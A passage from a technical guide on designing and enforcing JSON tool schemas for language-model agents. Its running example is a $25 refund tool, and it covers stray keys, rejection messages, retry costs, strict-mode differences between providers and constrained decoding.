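| `"notes": "Mug cracked"` | pays $25 and loses the memo | renames the key to `note`, pays $25 and keeps the memo | probably pays $25 and loses the memo |
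| `"dry_run": true` | pays $25 on a call that asked for a rehearsal | has no declared key to move it to | depends on the payment service |
| `"currency": "EUR"` | pays 25 dollars instead of 25 euros | would have to convert the amount | depends on the payment service |

In all three rows, rejecting the call means that no money is paid out and another attempt is needed. In the first row, that attempt is wasted, because the customer is owed $25, the call asks for $25, and the stray key affects only a line in the shop's records. If most stray keys were like `notes`, dropping them would be the sensible policy.

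A validator can't tell the three cases apart, which is also the problem with the "must ignore" rule. A person can guess from the key names, and a developer could turn those guesses into rules that drop `notes` and reject `dry_run`. But those rules are a deny-list, and they will miss `simulate`, `preview` and `test_mode`.

A second language model could do the guessing instead. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for a similar task, using a system that tests tool calls in a simulation before anyone runs them. Ordinary code first compares the arguments with the schema and rejects any that the schema doesn't define. Then a helper model looks for values that fit the schema but make no sense, such as `Apple Inc.` where a stock-price tool needs the ticker `AAPL`. In the test set, the code caught every formal error, while the helper models caught 63% to 71% of the errors of meaning,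 depending on the model. Judging whether a stray key matters is a different task, but it also depends on meaning, and a miss rate of around a third would be too high for payments.

Pi's stray keys show that whether an undeclared key is safe to drop can depend on what the tool already does and on the key's value. Dropping `requireUnique: true` would have changed nothing, because the tool already requires `oldText` to be unique in the file, according to the schema reproduced in *How to Build a Harness*. Dropping an empty `oldText2` would also be harmless. But if the model had put a second replacement in `oldText2` and `newText2`, a harness that dropped those keys would have made one edit and reported success, and the model would have continued as though it had made two.

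Of the four options, passing every key through is the hardest to defend for a tool that moves money. The result depends on code that the schema's author may never have read, and an undeclared key can reach the database, as `approval_status` did in the last section. Pass-through makes sense for a tool that stores or forwards arbitrary data, such as a logging tool.

### Repairs that nobody sees

Claude Code's client, as Ronacher describes it, is a large collection of repairs:

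- It accepts `old_str` as well as `old_string`, probably because Anthropic's documented text-editing tool uses the older name, and `path` as well as `file_path`.
- It fixes broken Unicode escapes, the codes that stand for special characters inside a JSON string.
- It converts some values to the right type.
- It deletes keys that it doesn't recognise.
- It looks for pieces of tool-call markup that have leaked into the model's visible text. When it finds some, it records the event and sends the call back for another try.

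Most of this happens silently. It seems to work, since Claude Code is a successful product and its users rarely have to think about malformed calls.

The repairs on the list carry different risks. An alias table contains substitutions that a developer has approved in advance, and `old_str` can only mean `old_string`. Pi rejects invented keys, but its conversion of old sessions is the same sort of repair, because the meaning of the old form is known exactly. Deleting unknown keys amounts to the drop policy, since it removes any undeclared key without a developer having established what that key means.

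For `issue_refund`, the shop could safely rename `notes` to `note` if the call doesn't already contain `note`, since one text would otherwise overwrite the other, and if the repaired call goes through the validator again. The harness should also log each repair with the names of the model and the tool. Because repaired refunds still succeed, a rise in logged repairs after a model upgrade might be the only sign that the new model handles the schema worse.

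The harness can also report a repair by adding a line to the tool's result, such as "ignored the undeclared key `notes`." This helps with the next call, but for `dry_run` the line comes too late, because the result arrives after the payment.

### What a useful rejection contains

Rejecting a call works only if the model can do something with the refusal. For this reason MCP keeps bad arguments, which come back to the model as a tool result, apart from requests that a server can't process at all, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The server reports those as protocol errors, and a harness need not show them to the model. For the refund with `dry_run`, the tool result might be:

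```json
{
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "issue_refund did not run. No money has moved. Undeclared key at the top level: dry_run. Accepted keys: order_id, amount_cents, reason, note. This tool has no test mode; every accepted call makes a real payment."
  }],
  "isError": true
}
```

A bare "invalid arguments" would not identify which of the four keys was wrong, so the model might change the order number. The message above names the key and its location. The location matters more in nested schemas, where `edits[2].matchCase` is much easier to find than `matchCase`. The message also lists the keys the tool accepts and states that nothing happened, to keep the model from telling the customer her money is on the way or treating the refund as half done.

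The last sentence of the message is there because, without it, the obvious correction is to delete `dry_run` and resend the rest of the call. The refund would then go out for real, just as if the key had been dropped in the first place, but after an extra attempt. Rejection does better than dropping the key only if the model accounts for the fact that no dry run is available, and then asks the support manager or looks up the order another way. Nothing guarantees that it will, so a shop worried about this could require a person to approve any refund that follows a rejected `dry_run`.

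Developers disagree about how much of the correction an error message should suggest. Zhang and colleagues told their helper model to name the invalid argument and explain the problem, but never to suggest a correct value. Pi 1.0.0 took the opposite approach for a feature in which the model writes short scripts that call Pi's tools. If a script asks for `tools.Bash`, the error suggests `tools.bash`, and for some malformed arguments it describes the expected form. The two policies are reasonably compatible because they cover different things. Names of tools and keys are already in the schema, so suggesting one reveals nothing new and can't mislead the model about the customer's order. Suggesting a value is riskier. If the refund tool responded to a malformed amount with "for example, 2500," some later refund would probably be for $25 regardless of what the customer had paid.

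Validation comes before execution, so the model can resend a rejected refund without risking a double payment. After a timeout, the payment may already have gone through, so a harness should handle the two errors differently. If the model issues three refunds in parallel and the harness rejects only the second, the harness has to tell the model that the other two went out, or the model may repeat all three.

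### What retries cost

Suppose every attempt at a call fails with probability 0.2, whatever happened before. The first attempt always takes place, a second follows 20% of the time, a third 4% of the time, and so on. The average number of attempts per successful call is therefore

1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

At a 20% failure rate, a session that needs 40 successful calls takes 50 attempts on average. At 10%, the rate Ronacher saw after removing the thinking blocks, it takes about 44.

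Without retries, a session of 40 calls would almost certainly fail, because the chance that all 40 pass the first time is 0.8 to the power of 40, or about 1 in 7,500. Retrying adds ten attempts, which use many tokens when the arguments are long. Pi's stray keys come at the end of an edit, after the model has written the whole replacement, so a rejected edit means writing it all again. A refund has only four short arguments, so the delay matters more than the tokens.

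A harness also needs a limit on attempts, since a model could in theory fail forever. With a limit of three, a call fails every attempt with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. Over 40 calls, the chance that at least one runs out of attempts is 27%. With a limit of five, that chance drops to about 1.3%.

All of this assumes that failures are independent, and Ronacher's account gives good reason to doubt it. Fresh requests never failed, while one long session failed about a fifth of the time. The failure rate depends on the transcript, which all calls in a session share. A team that measures a 20% failure rate across all its conversations might have no failures in half of them, while 40% of attempts fail in the other half.

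| | Every session at 20% | Half at 0%, half at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 20% | 20% |
| Average attempts for 40 calls | 50 | 53 |
| Sessions in which a call fails three times running | 27% | 46% |

The average number of attempts hardly changes. The share of sessions that break down rises far more, because 93% of sessions in the bad half break down. Uneven failure rates always raise the average number of attempts, because 1 / (1 − p) rises more steeply as the failure rate p grows. In the extreme case, one session in five fails on every attempt and the other four never fail. The measured first-attempt failure rate is still 20%, but retrying never helps.

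A rejection also adds the bad call and the error message to the transcript that caused the failure. The message may steer the model away from the key for the rest of the session, which would make the 20% estimate too pessimistic. Or the bad call may give the model another example to copy, making the next call more likely to fail. Ronacher gives no separate rate for second attempts, so his figures don't show which effect is stronger.

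If the transcript is the cause, changing it is a better remedy than sending the same request again. The harness could remove old thinking blocks, which halved the failures in Baudis's session. Once a corrected call has succeeded, the harness could hide the rejected call and its error from later requests. Since version 0.87.0, Pi has had a function that leaves a message out of what the model receives but keeps it in the stored history. The harness could also switch on strict mode for the retry, or start a new conversation with only the order number and the customer's request. For a refund, a third failure is a good point to hand the case to a person.

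### How much do schema checks add?

Two systems from 2026 combine schema checks with retries, and each raises accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Both evaluations also include a run without the argument checks, which makes it possible to estimate how much those checks contributed to the gain.

Gecko gives a model roughly what `dry_run` asks for, a rehearsal without consequences. Zhang and colleagues built it because trial and error with real tools can cost money and send emails that nobody can recall. A task goes through it like this:

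1. The model writes its tool calls to Gecko instead of the real tools.
2. Gecko checks each call as described above. A bad call brings back an error, and a good one brings back a made-up but plausible result from a helper model.
3. Gecko keeps a running description of what the calls would have changed, such as "apples in cart: 2."
4. A judge model writes a checklist from the task and compares it with that description. If anything is missing, the model gets the list of what remains and starts again from the original state.
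5. Once a rehearsal succeeds, the harness shows the successful plan to the model, which then does the task with the real tools. If three retries aren't enough, the model works without a plan.

On BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks, GPT-4o solved 61.0% alone and 72.0% with Gecko. Removing argument validation lowered the Gecko score to 70.5%, and removing the judge's feedback instead lowered it to 61.5%. So most of the gain came from telling the model that it hadn't finished the task, and argument checks contributed 1.5 points. Scores on this part of the benchmark move in steps of half a point, which suggests 200 tasks, so 1.5 points would be three tasks. That difference also includes the helper model's checks on meaning, because Zhang and colleagues removed both validation stages at once.

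The system in *Try, Check and Retry* has a different purpose, which is to help a model choose among many tools. It works without training the model:

1. **Try.** A keyword search picks the five tools that best match the request. The system puts each of them in a separate group with a share of the remaining tools, and adds one group that holds all five. The model receives the request once per group and writes a call, or nothing, each time.
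2. **Check.** Ordinary code discards every call that names a tool outside the list, has an undeclared key, lacks a required one or has a value of the wrong type.
3. **Retry.** The model receives the request again, this time with only the tools whose calls passed, and writes the final call.

Chen and colleagues ran the ablation on Qwen2.5-3B with 20 tools available. The model alone scored 53.54%, the full system scored 64.77%, and the system without the Check step scored 52.24%.

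| System and model | Model alone | Full system | Without argument checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gecko, GPT-4o | 61.0% | 72.0% | 70.5% |
| *Try, Check and Retry*, Qwen2.5-3B | 53.5% | 64.8% | 52.2% |

Schema checks appear to add 1.5 points in one system and 12.5 in the other, largely because the two systems use them for different purposes. The second system uses them to filter out unsuitable tools. When a group contains no suitable tool, the model may choose an unsuitable one anyway and invent arguments for it, and the check then rejects the tool because the arguments are invalid. A "retry" in this system means asking the model a new question with a shorter list of tools. The model never receives an error message, and the failed call isn't corrected. Without the filter, the unsuitable tools go into the final round and the grouping does more harm than good.

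The check also needs the grouping. When Chen and colleagues removed the Try step and kept the other two, accuracy fell to 36.79%, far below that of the model on its own. Adding a schema check to a weak model can evidently reduce accuracy, at least if the system uses the result to decide which tools to offer the model.

Both experiments removed the checks on keys, types and required arguments together, so neither isolates the effect of undeclared keys. They also used different models. Qwen2.5-3B is small and makes many formal mistakes, while GPT-4o probably makes few on these tasks, which left less for Gecko's checks to catch. The benchmarks also contain few cases like `dry_run`, in which a call would succeed but do the wrong thing because of an undeclared key. A refund tool needs protection from those calls, and a small gain on BFCL is weak evidence about them.

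The Gecko results give a clearer measure of the time and money that retries take. On simple single-call tasks, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 92.25% with no retries to 96.50% with up to three, and most of the improvement came from the first. The average time per task rose from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds and the average cost from about 1.0 to 2.6 cents, or around 37 cents for each additional task solved. These figures cover the whole system, including its simulated results and its judge. A plain schema check takes far less time and money, because ordinary code runs it in a fraction of a second and calls the model again only after a failure. For a $25 refund, either price is small compared with the cost of one wrong payment, but a coding agent that makes thousands of edits a day has more reason to keep the failure rate down.

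## How do you write a strict schema for a tool?

Many tools start out with a much looser schema than the closed one for `issue_refund`. A developer in a hurry might give the model a single argument and let it fill in whatever seems useful:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund a customer. Put everything we need in details.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
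      "details": { "type": "object" }
    },
    "required": ["details"]
  }
}
```

The schema lists no keys for `details`, so it allows any. For the cracked mug, the model might send this:

```json
{
  "details": {
    "customer_email": "dana@example.com",
    "order": "104233",
    "amount": "$25 (full refund)",
    "why": "mug arrived cracked",
    "return": "drop-off, courier on Friday"
  }
}
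```

The call passes, and so would one with an empty `details`. The code behind the tool has to find an order number that may be under `orderNumber` next time, turn `"$25 (full refund)"` into 2500 cents, and guess who is bringing the mug back. Closing the outer object wouldn't help, because these problems are all inside `details`. OpenAI suggests an "intern test" for tools, which is to check whether a person could use the function correctly with only the information the model gets. This tool fails because an intern would have to guess every key in `details`.

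The strict version below has the four arguments from before and a new optional one, `item_return`, for orders where the shop wants the item back.

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of one of the signed-in customer's paid orders. Every accepted call pays real money. If the customer has not given a full order number, ask for it.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
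    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "pattern": "^ORD-[0-9]{6}$",
        "maxLength": 10
      },
      "amount_cents": {
        "type": "integer",
        "minimum": 100,
        "maximum": 50000,
        "description": "Amount in US cents: $25 is 2500."
      },
      "reason": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["damaged", "late", "not_received", "other"]
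      },
      "note": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 500 },
      "item_return": {
        "description": "Leave out if the customer keeps the item.",
        "anyOf": [
          {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "method": { "type": "string", "const": "drop_off" }
            },
            "required": ["method"],
            "additionalProperties": false
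          },
          {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "method": { "type": "string", "const": "courier" },
              "pickup_date": { "type": "string", "format": "date" }
            },
            "required": ["method", "pickup_date"],
            "additionalProperties": false
          }
        ]
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "reason"],
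    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

### Leave out what the application already knows

The loose call included the customer's email address. The strict schema has no key for it, because the customer has signed in and the harness already has her account. The harness passes the account directly to the refund function, which takes the currency from the order. The model doesn't write these values, so it can't misspell them and a prompt injection can't change them.

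OpenAI's guide makes the same point with a refund example. If the customer has already picked an order from a menu, the tool should be `submit_refund()` with no arguments, and code should supply the order number. Dana, however, typed her order number into a message and may have several orders, so the model has to pass the number as an argument.

If an argument has only one permitted value, code can usually fill it in. In *Parameter types for tool use (function calling)*, Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, demonstrates the `const` keyword with a weather tool whose required `country` must be `"Canada"`. In the example, the model writes `"Canada"` in every call, but the program could have added it.

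Approvals should also stay out of the schema. Caldeira's bank-transfer tool has its approval code in the schema as a `const`, to demonstrate a model repairing a call. He warns that a production system should verify the approval on the server and keep it out of anything the client can read.

The code still has to check that the order belongs to Dana. Similarly, the Model Context Protocol guidance describes identifiers issued by a tool, such as a shopping basket number, as names rather than capabilities, and recommends checking the caller's authorization on every call.

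### Replace free text with values that code can use

`"mug arrived cracked"` becomes `damaged`, one of four permitted reasons. Anything the four reasons don't cover goes under `other`, with the details in `note`. Models are usually good at translating a user's words into permitted values. In another of Cohere's examples, a contact tool accepts only `customer` and `supplier`, and the model sends `supplier` when the user asks for "vendor contacts."

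According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, Claude may change the capitalization of a permitted value in an `enum` even in strict mode, typically in the first letter of a word after a space. Writing values as lower-case words joined by underscores, such as `not_received`, avoids this typical change. Anthropic also recommends ignoring case when comparing these values.

The pattern sets the format of the order number. In an example from Cohere, a user asks about product "7374 hgY," the pattern requires three capital letters followed by four digits, and the model sends `HGY7374`, which is probably what the user meant. But if Dana leaves a digit out of her order number, the model can satisfy the pattern only by making one up. OpenAI warns that a model will always try to follow the schema and may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema. The tool's description therefore includes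 an instruction to ask for a full number.

`"format": "date"` specifies a date such as `2026-12-11`. But by default, JSON Schema 2020-12 treats `format` as a label that validators needn't check, so `"Friday"` may pass unless the developer turns on format checking.

The limits on `amount_cents` reject the refunds of -2500 and 250000000 that previously got through. This shop never refunds less than a dollar, so the minimum is 100. That minimum also rejects the `25.00` that would have refunded 25 cents, along with every other refund under $100 that the model writes in dollars. It misses larger ones, so a $120 refund written as `120` would pay $1.20. The key's name and description should make that mistake rare.

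### Decide what the model must supply

The refund function can't run without an order, an amount and a reason, so those three are in `required`. The note is optional because many refunds don't have one. If the schema required it, the model would write a note every time, even when there was nothing to record.

For each optional key, the author also has to decide what its absence means. Leaving out `item_return` means the customer keeps the item, which is fine for a cracked mug. In a shop that sells cameras, a model that omitted the key by mistake would let the customer keep a camera. That shop should require the key and add a third choice, `keep`, so that the model has to write it explicitly. Anthropic also suggests making a key required when it has a sensible default and having Claude write the default out, though its reason is that optional keys make a schema take more work to enforce.

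### Make contradictions impossible to write

The loose call specified both a drop-off and a courier. Two separate keys, `return_method` and `pickup_date`, would still allow a drop-off with a pickup date or a courier without one. OpenAI's example of this fault is `toggle_light(on: bool, off: bool)`, which lets a model switch a light on and off in the same call and can be fixed by using a single key.

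A return needs different information for each method, so the strict schema uses `anyOf`, which requires the value to match at least one of the listed schemas. Suppose the model sends this:

```json
"item_return": { "method": "drop_off", "pickup_date": "2026-12-11" }
```

A call that combines `drop_off` with a `pickup_date` fails because it matches neither alternative. The first rejects `pickup_date` as an undeclared key, and the second requires the method to be `courier`. If the first alternative allowed undeclared keys, it would accept the date and the contradictory call would pass. The schema therefore needs `"additionalProperties": false` in three places, once for the whole call and once for each kind of return.

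Spelling out each valid combination of arguments makes schemas longer, and the model receives them with every request. *Designing functions for AI isn't the same as designing them for humans* (Nijholt, 2026) describes how Nijholt redesigned the 155 toolkits of MindRoom, his agent software, partly by merging related functions into one with an `action` key. The number of default functions fell from 729 to 298, the schemas shrank by half, and the models did as well or better on the tasks he tested. However, a merged function such as `email(action, to, message_id, subject, ...)` may accept combinations that make no sense, like archiving a message with a new subject. Ignoring the subject is harmless in that case, but a wrong refund costs much more than the extra tokens needed to spell out the valid combinations.

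Nijholt kept functions that read data in separate tools from functions that change it, so that an agent can have read-only access and a person can approve only the changes. The shop should likewise make looking up a past refund its own tool, not an `action` of `issue_refund`.

### The trap in combining closed schemas

Suppose the shop adds a tool for store credit that takes the same order number and reason. To avoid writing those keys twice, a developer puts them in a shared piece and combines it with the refund's own key (simplified here):

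```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "allOf": [
    {
      "properties": {
        "order_id": { "type": "string" },
        "reason": { "type": "string" }
      },
      "required": ["order_id", "reason"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    },
    {
      "properties": {
        "amount_cents": { "type": "integer" }
      },
      "required": ["amount_cents"]
    }
  ]
}
```

No call can pass, because the first piece rejects `amount_cents` and the second requires it. The extended address schema rejects every address for the same reason. JSON Schema's *Extending Closed Schemas* explains that `additionalProperties` recognizes only the properties declared in the same subschema.

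Moving the closing line to the outer level, next to `allOf`, looks like the obvious repair. It fails as well. The outer level has no `properties` of its own, so every key counts as undeclared there. The keyword that works at that level is `unevaluatedProperties`:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "allOf": [
    {
      "properties": {
        "order_id": { "type": "string" },
        "reason": { "type": "string" }
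      },
      "required": ["order_id", "reason"]
    },
    {
      "properties": {
        "amount_cents": { "type": "integer" }
      },
      "required": ["amount_cents"]
    }
  ],
  "unevaluatedProperties": false
}
```

The validator first checks both pieces and records that the first covers `order_id` and `reason` and the second covers `amount_cents`. Then it rejects any other key, such as `dry_run`.

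Setting `unevaluatedProperties` to `false` also works with alternatives, because it rejects any key that no passing subschema covers. Caldeira's `transfer_funds` accepts either an internal transfer between two accounts or a wire transfer with an IBAN and a SWIFT code. His strict schema lists the two forms under `oneOf`, which requires exactly one match, and sets `unevaluatedProperties` to `false` outside them. If a model adds an IBAN to an internal transfer, the wire form fails because its other required fields are missing. The internal form passes but doesn't cover the IBAN, so the call is rejected.

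Two mistakes are easy to make with this keyword. The first is to name a key only under `required`, which doesn't declare it, so the schema both requires and forbids the key. The second is to use a validator for an older version of JSON Schema. The keyword belongs to the 2019-09 and 2020-12 versions, according to the documentation for the schema editor Oxygen XML. A validator for an older version ignores keywords it doesn't support, so it would treat the working schema above as open and accept `dry_run` without a warning.

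### What MCP has required since July 2026

Until the July 2026 revision, a schema like the last one didn't fit MCP's definition of a tool. McBride and Hungerford (2026) explain in *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12*, the proposal behind the change, that the definition of `inputSchema` allowed only `type`, `properties` and `required`. The revision allows any keyword from JSON Schema 2020-12, as long as the top level still has `"type": "object"`.

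An author can therefore turn rules that used to be sentences in a description into rules that a validator checks. In Caldeira's loose version of `transfer_funds`, the description of `amount` mentions that transfers over $10,000 need an approval code, but the schema accepts a call without one. The ledger behind the tool then refuses the transfer, and the model gets back only the words "transfer rejected." His strict version uses `if` and `then`. The shop could do the same to insist on a note when the reason is `other`:

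```json
"if": {
  "properties": { "reason": { "const": "other" } },
  "required": ["reason"]
},
"then": { "required": ["note"] }
```

These lines go beside `properties` in the refund schema, which already declares `note`. McBride and Hungerford warn that older clients may fail to validate a schema that uses the newer keywords.

The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) sets the remaining rules:

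- A schema must be valid in its own version of JSON Schema, which is 2020-12 unless a `$schema` line names another. Every client and server has to support 2020-12.
- Software must not automatically fetch parts of a schema from the network. JSON Schema's `$ref` keyword can point to a web address, and a malicious tool could use it to make the harness request pages from the shop's internal network.
- If a schema depends on an outside part that the software hasn't fetched, the software should reject the schema instead of treating the missing part as permission for anything.
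- Software should limit how deep a schema goes or how long validation takes, because a hostile schema could tie up the validator.

None of these rules requires a closed schema, and MCP recommends one only for tools without arguments. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) collected the schemas of 5,778 tools on 106 MCP servers and found that all of them, as the registry served them, accepted undeclared keys at the top level.

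### What each provider accepts in strict mode

Strict mode works with a smaller part of JSON Schema than MCP allows, and each company supports a different part.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | `strict: true` on each tool | `strict: true` on each tool | `strict_tools` on the request |
| Closed objects | compulsory for every object | compulsory for every object | `additionalProperties` absent from the examples |
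| Required keys | all of them | the author's choice | at least one per tool |
| Optional value | the model writes null | the model leaves the key out | the model leaves the key out |
| Rules for values | `enum`, `pattern`, nine formats, numeric bounds | `enum`, simple patterns, ten formats; no numeric bounds or string lengths | `enum`, `const`, `pattern` and `format` in the examples |

Google uses a different format. Google Cloud's *Introduction to function calling* specifies a schema compatible with OpenAPI, a standard for describing web APIs. McBride and Hungerford point out that OpenAPI 3.0 marks a nullable value with `nullable: true`, while JSON Schema adds null to the list of types. A schema written for OpenAI's strict mode may therefore need changes to work with Google's Gemini models.

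The strict `issue_refund` schema needs different edits for OpenAI and Anthropic. For OpenAI, every key has to be in `required`, and the two optional ones have to accept null:

```json
"note": { "type": ["string", "null"] },
...
"required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "reason", "note", "item_return"]
```

`item_return` gets a third alternative, `{ "type": "null" }`. OpenAI's list of supported string rules includes `pattern` and `format` but not `maxLength`. However, OpenAI also names `maxLength` among the features that only fine-tuned models lack, so it is unclear whether other models support it. Fine-tuned models also lack patterns, formats and numeric bounds.

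Anthropic's API accepts the optional keys as they are, but it returns an error for a schema that contains `minimum`, `maximum` or `maxLength`, so the schema has to omit them. Anthropic's own flight-search example replaces the bounds with an `enum` that lists the permitted numbers of passengers, 1 to 10. This works for a small range, but an `enum` for refunds would need 49,901 entries.

Neither company lists `unevaluatedProperties` or `if` among its supported keywords. OpenAI also doesn't allow `anyOf` at the top level of a schema, which is one reason to keep the alternatives inside `item_return`. Strict mode requires a shared piece, like the one for refunds and store credit, to be written out as a flat list of keys in each tool. A small script can generate both lists so nobody has to maintain them by hand. Both companies also limit the size of schemas.

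OpenAI can turn on strict mode even when the developer hasn't asked for it. If a request to the newer Responses API doesn't set `strict`, OpenAI tries to convert the tool's schema to meet its strict rules. If that fails, it falls back to best-effort calling, and the tool in the response shows `strict: false`. The older Chat Completions API is non-strict by default. So the same tool definition can be strict on one API and not on the other, and an edit that makes a schema incompatible can turn off enforcement without an error. Developers who depend on strict mode can prevent this by setting `strict: true`, which makes OpenAI reject an incompatible schema.

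In strict mode, the model sends `"note": null` when it has no note to include, and a validator running the original `issue_refund` schema rejects that. The harness should delete null values from the two optional keys before validating the call. It shouldn't delete nulls everywhere, because some tools use null as an instruction, for example to clear a phone number.

### Move the remaining checks into code

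The shop can still enforce rules that strict mode can't. It can keep the full schema as its master copy, derive a simpler one for each provider, and use its own validator to check the model's finished call against the full version. The limits on `amount_cents` then apply whichever model the shop uses. For structured replies, Anthropic's Python toolkit likewise simplifies the developer's schema before sending it, then validates the response.

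A schema also can't look anything up, so some rules belong in the refund code whatever the provider supports:

```python
def check_refund(call, customer):
    order = find_order(call["order_id"])
    if order is None or order.customer_id != customer.id:
        return "This customer has no order with that number."

    refundable = order.paid_cents - order.refunded_cents
    if call["amount_cents"] > refundable:
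        return f"At most {refundable} cents can still be refunded."

    pickup = call.get("item_return", {}).get("pickup_date")
    if pickup and not courier_available(pickup):
        return "No courier is available on that date."
```

The first message is the same for a missing order and for someone else's order, so nobody can use the tool to find out which order numbers exist. The second check uses the order's current balance, so a repeated full refund fails. If two calls can arrive at once, the payment code also has to lock the order between the check and the payment.

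The schema and the function can stop matching as people edit them. OpenAI recommends generating the schema from the program's type definitions, or adding an automatic test that flags a change to one without the other.

### Test the schema before a model uses it

The shop needs two kinds of test. In the first, a developer sends fixed calls to the validator. This test needs no model and can run after every edit. In the second, a model receives real customer messages and writes the calls. Nijholt recommends using the weakest model one would reasonably deploy, because the best models can work with almost any schema, which hides the schema's faults.

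The fixed calls below all start from the $25 refund, `{"order_id": "ORD-104233", "amount_cents": 2500, "reason": "damaged"}`, and a validator checks each one against the full schema.

| Change to the call | Must | Likely fault if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| none | pass | a closed piece inside `allOf` |
| add `"note": "Mug cracked"` | pass | `note` missing from `properties` |
| add `"item_return": {"method": "drop_off"}` | pass | `pickup_date` required for both methods |
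| set the amount to 100, then to 50000 | pass | limits that exclude their end points |
| remove `order_id` | fail | incomplete `required` list |
| add `"dry_run": true` | fail | open top level, or a validator that drops unknown keys |
| add `"item_return": {"method": "drop_off", "dry_run": true}` | fail | open nested object |
| add `"item_return": {"method": "courier"}` | fail | `pickup_date` optional |
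| add a courier return with `"pickup_date": "Friday"` | fail | format checking turned off |
| set the amount to `"2500"` | fail | a validator that converts strings to numbers |
| set the amount to 25, then to -2500 | fail | missing lower limit |
| set the reason to `"broken"` | fail | missing `enum` |
| add a newline after the order number | fail | missing `maxLength` |

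## How is a schema enforced while the model writes, and does that harm its answers?

The tests above check finished calls, whereas strict mode blocks any text that would break the schema as the model writes. This technique, called constrained decoding, prevents most of the formal errors that a validator would otherwise catch. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether it also makes the model's answers worse.

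### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Nothing in this process prevents it from picking a token that breaks the JSON. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how constrained decoding changes the process:

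1. Before a schema's first use, the software compiles it into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every document the schema accepts.
2. While the model writes, the software keeps track of its position in the grammar, for example "inside the value of `reason`."
3. At each step, it works out which tokens could come next in a valid document and sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is called masking.
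4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It picks a token from those that remain, updates the position and goes back to step 3.

The allowed tokens change as the model writes. In OpenAI's example, an opening brace is valid at the start of a call but not after `{"val`, where the model is partway through a key.

Steps 3 and 4 fit in one formula. Let p(v) be the model's probability for token v, given everything written so far, and let Z be the total probability of all the allowed tokens. The new probability is

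q(v) = p(v) / Z if v is allowed, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model is calling the original `issue_refund`, which has four keys. It has written all four keys and has just written the closing quotation mark of the value for `note`. The probabilities below are illustrative, and the grammar allows no optional spaces.

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| `,` | 0.70 | 0 |
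| `}` | 0.25 | 1 |
| anything else | 0.05 | 0 |

A comma would have to introduce a fifth key, which the schema doesn't have. Only the closing brace is allowed, so Z is 0.25 and the brace's new probability is 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. The call ends there, even though the model strongly favored a comma. The stray keys in Pi's edit tool appeared at this kind of point.

Tokens don't always match the symbols of a grammar. A vocabulary may have a single token for a quotation mark followed by a comma, and the software has to block that token too when the note ends. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) handles this by analyzing the vocabulary and the grammar's symbols together in advance, which leaves less work for each step.

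The remaining work slows generation only a little. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), adding a JSON constraint in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, made generation take 1.05 to 1.27 times as long, depending on the model and the number of simultaneous requests. Verma had expected the constraint to at least halve the speed.

### A blocked key leaves no trace

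If the model was about to add `"dry_run": true`, constrained decoding has the same effect as dropping the key, and the shop pays out $25. A harness can log a key it drops, but constrained decoding leaves it nothing to log because the key is blocked before any code receives the call.

The shop therefore has to prevent that mistake before the model starts writing the arguments. The warning in the strict schema's description helps, and a separate tool for previewing refunds would help more.

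### Why complicated schemas cost more

Compiling the grammar causes a delay the first time a developer uses a schema. In 2024, OpenAI said the delay was under 10 seconds for typical schemas and up to a minute for complex ones. Later requests reuse the stored grammar. Anthropic keeps it for 24 hours after its last use and compiles a new one if the developer changes the schema's structure or the set of tools, but not if they only reword a description.

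The delay rules out some designs. If the shop listed Dana's own order numbers in an `enum` to stop the model from inventing one, almost every customer would need a new grammar and would have to wait while Anthropic compiled it. The stored schemas also lack some of the privacy protections that conversations get, and Anthropic forbids protected health information in them, so a pharmacy couldn't put a patient's prescriptions in an `enum`.

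Optional keys make a grammar much bigger. According to Anthropic, each one roughly doubles a portion of the grammar's state space, meaning the set of positions the software has to tell apart. An optional key can be present or absent, so two of them have four combinations, ten have 1,024, and 24 have nearly 17 million. A well-built grammar doesn't need a separate position for every combination, but the growth is still fast enough that Anthropic sets limits:

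- 20 strict tools per request
- 24 optional parameters
- 16 parameters with a union type, which means `anyOf` or a list of types such as `["string", "null"]`
- 180 seconds to compile

The limits apply to the total across all strict schemas in a request. The full `issue_refund` schema has two optional keys, `note` and `item_return`, and `item_return` is also a union. Twelve such tools would reach the limit of 24 optional parameters. The version rewritten for OpenAI makes both keys required but nullable, so it has two unions and no optional parameters. Eight such tools would reach Anthropic's limit on unions.

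A request can stay within all these counts and still fail, because Anthropic also limits the size of the compiled grammar. Its first recommendation for developers who hit the limits is to mark only critical tools as strict. For the shop, that would mean marking `issue_refund` but not the tool that looks up past refunds.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Constrained decoding works well at the job it was designed for. On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, a GPT-4o model trained to follow them matched 93% of the time, and constrained decoding raised this to 100%. Anthropic's guide to strict tool use concludes that developers have "No need to validate and retry tool calls." That is too strong, because both companies also document exceptions:

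- If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, it writes a refusal instead of the output the schema describes. Anthropic's API still returns the status code for success and marks the refusal in a field called `stop_reason`.
- If the response reaches its maximum length, it stops wherever it happens to be, possibly in the middle of a value.
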